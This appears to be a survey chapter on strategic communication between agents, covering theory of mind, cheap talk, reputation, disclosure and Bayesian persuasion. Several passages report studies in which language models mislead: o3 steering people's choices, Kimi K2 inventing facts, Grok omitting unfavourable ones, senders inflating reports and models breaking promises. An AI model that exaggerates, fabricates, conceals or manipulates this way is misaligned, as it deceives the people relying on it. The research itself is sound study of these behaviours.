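The agent in this example reasons at level 2. Its model of its partner is at level 1, and that partner models the agent at level 0. A level-0 agent has no model of any speaker, so it can't use Bayes' rule to interpret a message. Gmytrasiewicz suggests treating it as a *literal listener*, which mixes the reported probability with its own:

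new belief = (1 − β) × old belief + β × reported belief

The agent could learn the weight β from experience, raising it if relying on messages increases its reward. A literal listener can lose information by averaging its belief with a partner's, because its confidence drops whenever the partner reports a weaker belief. It also doesn't consider why a speaker sent a message, so a speaker with different rewards can easily mislead it by reasoning one level deeper.

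The *Rational Speech Acts* model of human language, which goes back to work by Frank and Goodman in 2012, starts from a literal listener too. Suppose a box has a red bulb and a green one, and either the red bulb alone is lit or both are. Each case has a probability of 0.5. The speaker can say "red" or "green". The model then has three steps:

1. A literal listener that hears "red" gives each case a probability of 0.5, because the word is true of both. If it hears "green", it is certain that both bulbs are lit.
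2. The speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability it would lead the literal listener to give the true case. If both bulbs are lit, that is 1 for "green" and 0.5 for "red", so the speaker says "red" a third of the time. If only the red bulb is lit, it always says "red".
3. A listener that knows this hears "red" and computes 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 for the red bulb alone.

A listener who hears "red" now infers that only the red bulb is lit, because a speaker who saw both bulbs lit would probably have said "green". The agents in Spiegel and colleagues' drawing experiments used the same kind of reasoning to read a scribble as a palm tree. In the basic version of the model, the speaker wants only to be understood. In Gmytrasiewicz's version, the speaker instead aims to maximize its expected reward, so it may gain by being misunderstood.

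The calculations quickly become too large. If an agent considers M models of its partner at each of l levels, it has to solve about M^l single-agent planning problems, or 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Planning is PSPACE-hard over a limited number of steps and undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case) over an unlimited number. The framework also doesn't specify what language the agents use or how they generate every possible insincere message.

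### Agents that predict themselves

In a finite hierarchy, an agent never considers that its partner might reason as deeply as it does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised agent without this limit. The agent has beliefs about whole *universes*, each a complete account of how the world and the agent develop together, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each universe also includes the other agents and their predictions about the idealised agent.

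The agent starts by giving some probability to every computable universe, with more for simpler ones, and updates by Bayes' rule. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth even while other agents keep learning. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its predictions. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with *reflective oracles*, mathematical devices that give answers about programs that can consult the same oracle. They prove that the resulting agents can predict one another consistently, and describe this as infinite-order theory of mind.

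Such an agent can also treat its own choices as evidence about agents that resemble it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In standard game theory, defecting is the rational choice even against an exact copy of oneself. An agent that treats its choices as evidence expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is rational, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. A sender could use the same idea to predict how a similar recipient will interpret a message, by considering how it would interpret the message if it were the recipient.

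No real computer could run this agent, but Meulemans and colleagues offer it as a possible gold standard for practical methods. They note one similarity to agents built on language models, which also predict both what they will observe and what they will do.

### Learning a model of the recipient

In practice, an agent can learn its model of other agents from their behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 as *machine theory of mind*. Their network, ToMnet, observes many agents to learn what behaviour to expect in general, then adapts its predictions after watching a new agent for a few steps. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), such networks can infer agents' false beliefs when those agents see only part of their environment. However, ToMnet only observed agents and did not choose messages to send them.

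*TOM2C* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) used a similar network to decide who should receive a message. In one task, cameras turn to keep moving targets in view. Each camera uses the others' positions and directions to estimate which targets they can see, predicts which targets they will choose to cover, and then decides whom to contact. Its message to a teammate is its prediction of which targets that teammate will cover. This is useful because the teammate hasn't chosen yet and can take the others' expectations into account.

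The cameras at first learned to send far more messages than they needed. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the goals each recipient would choose with and without the messages it received. If the KL divergence between the two distributions over goals was below a threshold, they trained the senders to stop contacting that recipient. The test considers all the messages a recipient gets together, so it doesn't show which one mattered.

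With four cameras and five targets, the method scored 75. The best of the other learned methods scored 71, and a search program that could see everything scored 80. Removing the model of other cameras lowered the score more than removing the messages did, but it also disrupted how the cameras chose which others to contact. Training used each camera's true observations and goals as the correct answers, which an agent dealing with unfamiliar agents wouldn't have.

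Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made predicting beliefs part of the reward:

reward = task reward − w × average error in predicting other agents' beliefs

where w is a weight. An agent can reduce the error by learning to predict others better, or by acting in ways that make their beliefs more predictable, for instance by telling them something. A predictable false belief counts as much as a predictable true one.

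They tested this in a game where two cooperating agents try to stay near a target landmark and keep an adversary away from it. The adversary has to infer from their movements which of two landmarks is the target. When the cooperating agents earned the extra reward, their average score rose from 2.2 to 2.8 and the adversary's fell from −15.2 to −17.8. When the adversary earned it instead, its score rose to −14.0 and the cooperating agents' score fell to 1.6. These are preliminary results from one simple game with five random starts, but they suggest that predicting beliefs can help both an agent that hides information and one that seeks it.

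A sender needs to know what its recipient would do with different beliefs. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tests a network on this question. Simulated pedestrians each walk to one of 24 places, such as food outlets or classrooms. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The network estimates these preferences and beliefs from past and recent walks. It then uses both estimates and the pedestrian's path so far to predict the destination.

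Because the network represents beliefs separately, the researchers could edit them halfway along a walk so that the pedestrian believed its actual destination was closed. This lowered the predicted probability of that destination by 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. After accounting for repeated walks by the same pedestrian, the first result was borderline, but the second held up. Editing the preferences had a much larger effect, raising the probability of the newly preferred kind of place by 13 to 34 points. A sender that used this network to plan a message saying "the café is closed" would therefore expect the message to have very little effect.

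### Does a sender need a model of beliefs?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs an explicit model of other agents' beliefs or only needs to predict their behaviour well. The network that Jaques and colleagues trained to predict other agents' actions had no separate representation of beliefs. A sender that has seen a recipient respond to "red" a thousand times can predict the next response without modelling the recipient's beliefs. An explicit model should help more in new situations, such as when the recipient has just learned something that makes it distrust the sender.

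The pedestrian experiment supports both sides. In the ordinary tests, a version of the network without beliefs was within one percentage point of the full version, so beliefs were hardly needed to predict destinations. But Doering and colleagues also tested combinations of false beliefs that hadn't occurred in training. When pedestrians were halfway along their path, the structured network predicted the correct destination 34% of the time for familiar pedestrians and 38% for new ones. A network that learned from the same information about beliefs and preferences, but didn't have to base its predictions on them, was correct 28% and 29% of the time. Part of this advantage may come from the explicit preferences rather than the beliefs.

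#### Planning what others will see

Language models are harder to test, because they can learn to talk about beliefs without using them to plan. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by controlling what the characters saw. One goal might be for Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. The model can bring both of them into the room, send Liam out, and then move Ava elsewhere. Other goals involved beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

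GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat human participants. Both models and people did better when the intended beliefs were true. For each task, Slater and colleagues also told the models a story that led to the same beliefs and asked questions about it. The table shows the results for tasks with false beliefs.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
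|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

The four models answered questions about beliefs about equally well but differed greatly in their ability to bring beliefs about. GPT-5 also completed 73% of the tasks whose questions it got wrong, so its answers were a poor guide to what it could do. The experiment doesn't show how GPT-5 completed the tasks. Its success varied more than people's did between settings such as a hospital and a wedding, which may mean it relied partly on associations between words. The task was also simplified, because the characters went wherever the model sent them.

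#### Choosing what to tell

In those tasks, the model knew everything that determined the characters' beliefs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a sender has to find this out. A persuader wants a recipient to choose a particular one of three policy proposals, which each affect three things the recipient may like or dislike. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the recipient doesn't know four of them. The recipient will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns only a particular two of those four, but a different proposal if it learns them all.

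In the first experiment, the recipient was a program that always chose the best proposal given what it knew. It believed every fact it received and answered questions truthfully, but volunteered nothing. The persuader could see what the recipient knew and valued in one condition, but had to ask in the other. Two further experiments used human recipients, first with assigned values and then with their own. The table shows how often persuaders succeeded.

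| Recipient | Persuader | Knowledge and values hidden | Knowledge and values revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

OpenAI's model o3 could use a description of the program's knowledge and values but failed when it had to build one itself. In the hidden condition, it asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game on average, while people asked 6.1 and revealed 2.5. Revealing too much often defeats the purpose in this game. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning with a causal model of the recipient's mind. They add that its failure could instead reflect limits in memory or multi-step planning, or difficulty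 with such an uncooperative partner.

With human recipients, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, even when it asked almost no questions. The facts it revealed don't explain this, because the program would have chosen o3's proposal only 2% of the time if given the same facts as the people with assigned values in the hidden condition. People often volunteered what they knew or wanted. They could also choose the persuader's proposal when two options seemed equally good, whereas the program always kept its first choice in a tie. When people judged the proposals by their own values, o3 could try to change those values. The 94% comes from only 18 games, but o3's lead over human persuaders in that condition was statistically significant.

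These results suggest that a sender can influence a cooperative recipient without modeling its beliefs, but needs to know what a strict recipient believes and wants. Newer models have since overtaken both o3 and GPT-5, so the scores are less useful for judging current systems than for showing that a model can be good at influencing recipients or at modeling their beliefs without being good at both.

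#### Adding explicit beliefs to language models

A correct answer about nested beliefs doesn't prove that a model has worked through them. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports that when language models get such questions wrong, they often retrieve evidence for a shallower chain of beliefs. For example, a model asked where A thinks B thinks the tiger is might answer with where B thinks it is. The paper therefore proposes judging a question's difficulty by the information needed to answer it instead of by the number of times "thinks" appears.

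Some researchers respond by adding the missing structure. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) presents REC-ToM, a method that constructs one character's view of events, then a second character's view within the first, until the question is simply what is true in the final view. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) moves belief updating out of the language model and into a separate program, which applies Bayes' rule to each observation and gives the model only the resulting probabilities to act on. This method so far handles one agent in a world whose rules don't change. Extending it to several agents would also require beliefs about the other agents' policies, and the paper names the interactive POMDP as one way to represent them.

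## When a self-interested sender can be believed

A recipient that knows what a sender wants can allow for it when reading the sender's messages. In the lamp game, B can believe A if the robots share every point, and should ignore A's words if A scores whenever B presses red. Most senders have interests that partly match the recipient's. Economists have studied how much such senders can convey by *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send, not binding and impossible for the recipient to check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender with partly different interests can still convey something true, but only in coarse terms.

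### Why exact honesty unravels

Suppose that A inspects a room and B cleans it. The state ω is how dirty the room is, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A sees ω and sends one message, and B then chooses an amount of cleaning, a. B wants the cleaning to match the dirt, while A wants slightly more:

B's reward = −(a − ω)²

A's reward = −(a − ω − b)²

The number b is A's *bias*. Both robots know it, and here it is 0.1.

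If A reported every state exactly and B believed it, a report of "0.4" would lead to 0.4 units of cleaning. A would prefer 0.5, which it could get by reporting "0.5". If B expected this and subtracted 0.1 from each report, A would do better by adding 0.2, and so on. No other code that reveals every state is an equilibrium either, because if B could work out the exact state from every message, then when A saw 0.4, it could send the message for 0.5 and get its ideal result.

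### Reports that give only a range

A cannot exaggerate slightly if it has only a few messages to choose from. Suppose A says "low" when the state is below some boundary t and "high" when the state is above it. B's best response is the average state in the reported range, which is the midpoint because all states are equally likely.

An A that sees exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred "high", so would an A that saw a state just below t, and that A would stop saying "low". At the boundary, A's ideal amount of cleaning is t + b. Its losses are the same for too much cleaning as for too little, so it is indifferent only if t + b lies halfway between B's two actions. If the lower range runs from x to t and the upper one from t to y, this means

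t + b = ½ × [(x + t)/2 + (t + y)/2]

which simplifies to

y − t = (t − x) + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If two neighboring ranges were equally long, the boundary between them would lie halfway between B's two actions, and A, whose ideal action at the boundary is b higher, would choose the upper message. Making the upper range 4b longer raises its midpoint by 2b, which raises the halfway point by b, to A's ideal.

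With b = 0.1, the two lengths differ by 0.4 and add up to 1, so they are 0.3 and 0.7. A says "low" when the value is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and B responds with 0.15 or 0.65.

| State A sees | A's ideal action | Distance from 0.15 | Distance from 0.65 | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | "low" |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | either |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | "high" |

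If A sees 0.2, it would like B to do a little more than 0.15, but the only alternative is 0.65, which is much too high. B can therefore believe "low".

Three ranges won't fit, because even if the shortest had no length, the other two would take up 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. In general, N ranges fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. That allows at most seven ranges at a bias of 0.01, and at 0.25 or above A can't convey anything. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this *partition* form under much broader assumptions about the state and the rewards. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the existence proof and supplied a correct version, so the theorem still holds.

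The table shows each robot's average loss at b = 0.1.

| What A conveys | B's loss | A's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 0 | 0.010 |
| "Low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |

On average, both robots would do best if A's reports were exact. A has an incentive to exaggerate only once it has seen the room. It would therefore gain by committing to honesty beforehand, but cheap talk doesn't allow that.

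### Babbling

There is always another equilibrium, called *babbling*. A chooses its words without regard to the state, B ignores them and does 0.5 units of cleaning every time, and neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Babbling is an equilibrium even if the robots' interests are identical. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes its counterpart in reinforcement learning as a channel that the agents ignore. Many of the agents that Eccles and colleagues trained got stuck ignoring the channel.

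At b = 0.1 the robots could therefore end up in either of two equilibria, and at b = 0.01 in any of seven, which have from one to seven ranges. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one they reach. Before A sees the room, both robots prefer the most informative equilibrium, but neither can bring it about alone. The theory also doesn't determine which word goes with which range.

Theorists narrow the set of possible equilibria by adding assumptions. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, gave the sender a second channel with a penalty for misreporting, and restricted what the recipient may infer from an unexpected message. This leaves a smaller class of equilibria, and the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk as the penalty shrinks. Another approach is to observe which equilibria learning agents reach.

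### What each assumption contributes

The result depends on the recipient being rational. If B took every number literally, A could report 0.1 more than the true state and get exactly what it wanted for any state up to 0.9.

B also has to know A's bias. If B wrongly believed that A was unbiased, it would be as easy to exploit as a literal-minded recipient. If B is unsure of the bias, each message changes its beliefs about both A and the room, as in the lamp game where B suspected that A might always say "red".

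Allowing only one message rules out questions, replies and later meetings, so exaggerating can't hurt A later. Longer conversations can support equilibria that a single message can't. The assumptions of a uniform state and squared losses matter less. They put B's actions at the midpoints of the ranges and make neighboring ranges differ in length by exactly 4b, but other assumptions can still produce ranges of different lengths.

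### What makes a sender credible

The closer the sender's interests are to the receiver's, the smaller its bias, and the more and narrower the ranges it can credibly report. If the states come in steps, even a biased sender can be completely honest. Suppose a room's value can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and A has a bias of 0.05. A would rather have B act on the true value, which is 0.05 below A's ideal, than on the next value up, which is 0.15 above it.

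A sender whose bias stays the same can still benefit from honesty if the game is repeated. Suppose that B discovers how dirty each room was while cleaning it, and never believes A again after a false report. Exaggerating once raises A's payoff by 0.01, but being ignored lowers it by 0.083 in every later round. If the game has no known last round, honesty is the better choice whenever A's discount factor is above about 0.11. But A could also build trust and then exploit it. At a discount factor of 0.9, A would gain by lying about a room that mattered more than 75 times as much as each later one.

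Sobel studied this kind of credibility in 1985. According to the summary in *The Confidence Game* (2026), a sender may communicate more honestly over repeated interactions to build credibility. *The Confidence Game* itself models agents that vary in both honesty and ability and earn a reward when someone delegates a task to them, so they have to weigh that reward against their future reputation. Reputation gives a sender a reason to be honest only if the sender would lose something by not being believed. In the lamp game, an A that wants red would lose nothing, because it gets red half the time whether it reports honestly or B ignores it and picks at random.

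*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with the models of *verifiable disclosure* that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, where the recipient can check the evidence, so a sender can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose that A now wants as much cleaning as possible and can either show B a genuine photograph of the room or show nothing. If A never showed one, B would do 0.5 units of cleaning, so an A with a room dirtier than 0.5 would gain by showing it. B would then infer from silence that the room was between 0 and 0.5, and would do 0.25 units. Now every A with a room above 0.25 has a reason to show its photograph, and this continues until only an A with a spotless room has nothing to gain from showing it. Theorists call this *unravelling* too, but here it leads to full disclosure. It depends on B knowing that A has a photograph, because if the camera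 sometimes fails, A may be silent only because it has nothing to show.

A penalty for sending a message can also make it credible, provided that the penalty depends on what the sender knows. Suppose A scores one point when B presses red, and B presses whatever colour A names. If A always loses 0.5 points for saying "red", A still gains by saying it whatever the lamp's colour, so B still learns nothing from the word. If A instead loses 1.2 points for saying "red" when the lamp is green and nothing when it is red, A says it only when it is true.

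### Learners in the cheap-talk game

Simple learning agents can find partition equilibria without being told about them. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two independent reinforcement learners play a version of the cheap-talk game with six states, six messages and eleven actions. Each learner kept a table of how well its choices had worked and experimented less over time. Neither kept a record of individual rounds, so reputation played no part. The researchers ran the game 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5.

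Every run converged, mostly to an equilibrium. Even when the agents did not reach one, neither could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by changing its policy. The agents conveyed less information as the bias rose. Between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one, and they babbled only when babbling was the sole equilibrium (above about 0.3 in this six-state version). Below 0.1, complete honesty is an equilibrium because the states are discrete, but the agents reached it only when the bias was nearly zero. Agents that experimented more came closer to the most informative equilibrium.

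The pattern held with other numbers of states and other reward formulas. But when low states were more common than high ones, the recipient did worse than if it had ignored every message, while the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

A recipient that adapts faster changes the outcome. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a learning sender and a recipient that always knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally. With no bias, they proved that babbling doesn't last. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in a certain state, the recipient's response to that message moves towards the state, which makes the message more rewarding to send in that state. In simulations with 21 states, the sender reached at least 98% of the possible benefit, but its experiments kept it from reaching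 all of it. Any message might have been a random trial, so the recipient responded cautiously, and the sender learned to exaggerate to compensate.

Calvano and colleagues proved that a biased sender never settles at an equilibrium. In their simulations, the sender kept inflating its reports of lower states while the recipient kept adjusting. Both did better on average than in the best equilibrium, because the sender's reports stayed close to full honesty even as they shifted. Condorelli and Furlan's sender did settle, perhaps because the recipient also learned slowly and both agents eventually stopped experimenting. How informative a biased learner is therefore depends on both its bias and how quickly its recipient adapts.

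### Eight language models as senders

Language models start the game with habits from their training instead of learning it from scratch. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in 39,569 calls. In each call, a model received the exact state, its bias, what its own payoff depended on, and a request for one short message. Some of the basic prompts were neutral, while others instructed the model to maximise its payoff or stressed honesty. The recipient was a statistical program, or *decoder*, that estimated the average state behind each message.

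The table gives the mutual information between the state and the decoder's action, scaled so that 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact reports | 1.00 | 1.00 |
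| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models conveyed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows, and nearly the same amount whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty. They typically reported the state plus their bias instead of giving a range. For example, a model with a bias of 0.12 would report "0.52" when the state was 0.40. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum.

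The decoder had learned from the models' own messages and could undo the exaggeration, so the models gained nothing from it. A recipient that took the number literally would have done what the sender wanted. The reports alone therefore don't show whether the models were trying to mislead. Whether such an exaggeration is deceptive depends on the definition of deception.

#### Ability and inclination

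The researchers then told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, to see if the models could work out where the ranges begin and end. As a control, the researchers also gave them a number two higher than the true number, which is impossible at every bias tested. The table shows how often each model stated a range from the true equilibrium, giving the lowest and highest rates across the four biases. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering.

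| Model | Given the true number | Given an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (reasoning) | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 (reasoning) | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (reasoning) | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 (reasoning) | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models could produce the equilibrium but didn't use it without the hint, so they gave exact reports more because they were inclined to than because they were unable to do otherwise. It is less clear whether they derived the ranges, since the formula is standard and was probably in their training data. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash often corrected the impossible number, which is some evidence that it calculated the ranges itself.

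Giving exact reports was also better for the sender in this experiment, because the decoder adjusted to whatever code a model used. A fully revealing sender with a bias of 0.12 would lose 0.014 on average, compared with 0.050 for one that gave the equilibrium ranges. The hint made the sender worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

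#### An error in the decoder

The original decoder nearly hid the difference between the models. It took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. This worked when every message was a plain number such as "0.52". But after the hint, a model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another, and the decoder put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium ranges in 80% of its messages, but the analysis reported only two ranges and an information score of 0.17.

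The corrected decoder handles each type of message separately: it reads a stated range as its midpoint, a plain number as before, and a label such as "Interval 7" as the average of the states in which the model used it. With this decoder, the result for GPT-5.5 was six ranges and 0.54, close to the equilibrium values of seven ranges and 0.53. The percentages above come from a direct comparison of each message's wording with the equilibrium ranges, which uses no fitted decoder. Another part of the analysis also had to be fixed because it could never report more than two ranges, whatever the data.

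### Claims that a recipient can partly check

Job applications and insurance claims usually mix checkable facts with statements that no one can check. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), language models play MixTalk, a game with the same mix. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It pays for each claim it makes, and the rewards encourage it to report some facts accurately and inflate others. The recipient can pay for a limited number of checks before it guesses all the facts. A sender caught lying about a checkable fact pays a penalty.

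Five models played both roles in 30 versions of the game, and every pairing played 90 games at each size. The table gives their ratings, calculated from head-to-head results.

| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.07 |

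Mahmud and colleagues say that models that were better in one role were largely worse in the other. That is roughly true of the first four models, but GPT-4.1 mini, the only non-reasoning model, had the lowest rating in both roles. Kimi K2 Thinking did well as a sender in the smaller game by inventing and exaggerating facts. In the larger game, its inventions were exposed more often, and Grok overtook it.

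To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers had Grok send messages to GPT-5 mini under two other sets of rules. With no checks and no charge for claims, Grok invented and exaggerated far more, and GPT-5 mini's guesses were the least accurate. When GPT-5 mini automatically saw the truth about any fact Grok mentioned, its guesses were the most accurate. Grok mostly stopped inventing facts under these rules, but it left out unfavourable ones.

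Disclosure theory predicts that such omissions will fail because the recipient will assume the worst. In the larger MixTalk game, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini instead guessed that omitted facts had values close to their usual average. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a sender pays to make claims and may stay silent to save money. But it means checkable evidence discouraged selective silence less than the photograph example suggests.

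### Cheap talk in repeated games

Agents can also use cheap talk to announce what they intend to do. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate isn't credible, because defecting still gives the sender a higher payoff. Repeating the game could make such promises credible, and two studies from 2026 tested this with small language models that exchanged one sentence before each choice.

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The experiment covered four models and six descriptions of the situation, with 100 games for each combination. Messages made the average cooperation rate follow a significantly smoother path in 17 of the 24 combinations. With the randomness removed from the models' outputs, messages made the path smoother in 11 combinations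 and less smooth in two, both of which described the game as a social interaction. In networks of 50 agents, one-word messages sometimes made behaviour less steady than no messages did.

Lorè and colleagues extended the design to four games and 19,200 pairs of agents. Agents switched options between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, choices became steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and less steady in five. Average rewards also rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, depending on the game.

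This is weak evidence that the agents believed each other. Much of the effect came from two models that alternated almost mechanically when they had no messages. One of the games, Harmony, involves no conflict, and the same option is best whatever the other player does. Qwen 2.5 7B still switched 99.8% of the time in Harmony without messages, and 9.3% with them. A player in that game doesn't need a promise, so trust can't easily explain the change. Unrelated filler text also steadied Qwen in the earlier replays, which suggests that some of the effect comes from adding text of any kind.

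*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier language models easily break public promises out of self-interest. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game declared what they intended to do next. These declarations improved the group's results by helping agents anticipate one another, but some agents used them to mislead their neighbours, especially when the instructions explicitly permitted deception. False declarations were less effective when agents could consider one another's past actions.

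## Committing in advance to what the recipient will learn

In the cleaning example, robot A would do better on average if it could commit to exact reports before inspecting the room. *Information design* studies what a sender can achieve by committing in advance. The sender first fixes a *signalling scheme*, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state of the world. It then sees the state and sends a message drawn from the scheme. The recipient knows the scheme, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and chooses the action that is best for itself.

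Economists call influence of this kind *Bayesian persuasion*. In a survey of the field, Kamenica (2019) contrasts it with two other ways of changing what people do, by changing their incentives or by making an action easier. The scheme may produce misleading messages in some states, as long as the recipient knows how often.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) introduced the theory with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The judge scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half (ties go in the prosecutor's favour). The prosecutor scores 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Before learning the facts, the prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests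 to order, and must then report whatever the investigation finds.

The best investigation reports "guilty" every time the defendant is guilty and 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that only half of these 60 are guilty but convicts them all, because a 50% chance of guilt is just enough to convict.

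| What the investigation reveals | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 70% |
| The exact truth | 30% | 100% |
| The prosecutor's best scheme | 60% | 70% |

The judge is right no more often than with no investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits. If the prosecutor could instead choose the report after seeing the facts, the prosecutor would report "guilty" every time, so the judge would ignore the report and acquit everyone.

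### Why beliefs must average to the prior

A scheme can spread the judge's beliefs out, but it can't move their average. If the judge's belief after message m is p(state | m), then

Σ p(m) × p(state | m) = Σ p(state, m) = p(state)

where the sums run over the messages. Under the best scheme, the judge's belief in guilt is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, which averages to the prior of 0.3. This also shows why no scheme can do better. The judge's belief is at least 0.5 in every case that ends in conviction, so if the conviction rate were above 60%, the average belief would be above 0.3.

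Kamenica and Gentzkow note that Bayes' rule puts no other limit on the beliefs a scheme can produce. To produce the belief μ with probability p(m), the sender sends message m in state s with probability p(m) × μ(s) / p(s), where p(s) is the prior probability of s. For the "guilty" report on an innocent defendant, this is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7.

The best scheme can also be found on a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. A scheme with two messages corresponds to two points on this graph, and its average payoff is the height of the straight line between them where the belief equals the prior, 0.3. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has a height of 0.6 there, and no other line between two points on the graph is higher.

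Doing the same for every prior gives the *concave closure*, the lowest curve that stays on or above the graph and never bends upwards. Finding it is called *concavification*. Here the closure rises in a straight line until the prior reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. A sender gains from persuasion wherever the closure lies above the original graph, which for the prosecutor means any prior between 0 and 0.5. With a higher prior, the judge would convict anyway. In the cleaning example, A's average loss is the variance of B's belief plus the square of the bias, so A's best scheme removes all of B's uncertainty.

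The prosecutor's scheme leaves no margin for error. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not how many are guilty. If earlier prosecutors all used the best scheme, half of those convicted and none of those acquitted were guilty, so 20% of defendants were guilty. But if everyone convicted and almost half of those acquitted were guilty, the share would be close to 70%. A prosecutor who assumed 30% when the truth was 20% would send too many false reports. After a "guilty" report, the judge would put the probability of guilt at only 0.37, and so would never convict.

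### Recommendations and linear programs

A scheme never needs more messages than the recipient has actions. Suppose the prosecutor uses five different reports, three of which lead the judge to convict. Replacing those three with the single word "convict" changes nothing, because if convicting is best after each of them, it is also best for a judge who knows only that it was one of the three. This is a version of the *revelation principle*. Each message then amounts to a recommended action, and the recipient must be willing to follow it. The *obedience constraints* state this condition for every recommended action a and every alternative a′:

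Σ p(s) × φ(a | s) × [r_B(s, a) − r_B(s, a′)] ≥ 0

Here φ(a | s) is the probability that the scheme recommends a in state s, r_B is the recipient's reward, and the sum runs over the states. The sender chooses φ to maximise its own average reward:

Σ p(s) × φ(a | s) × r_A(s, a)

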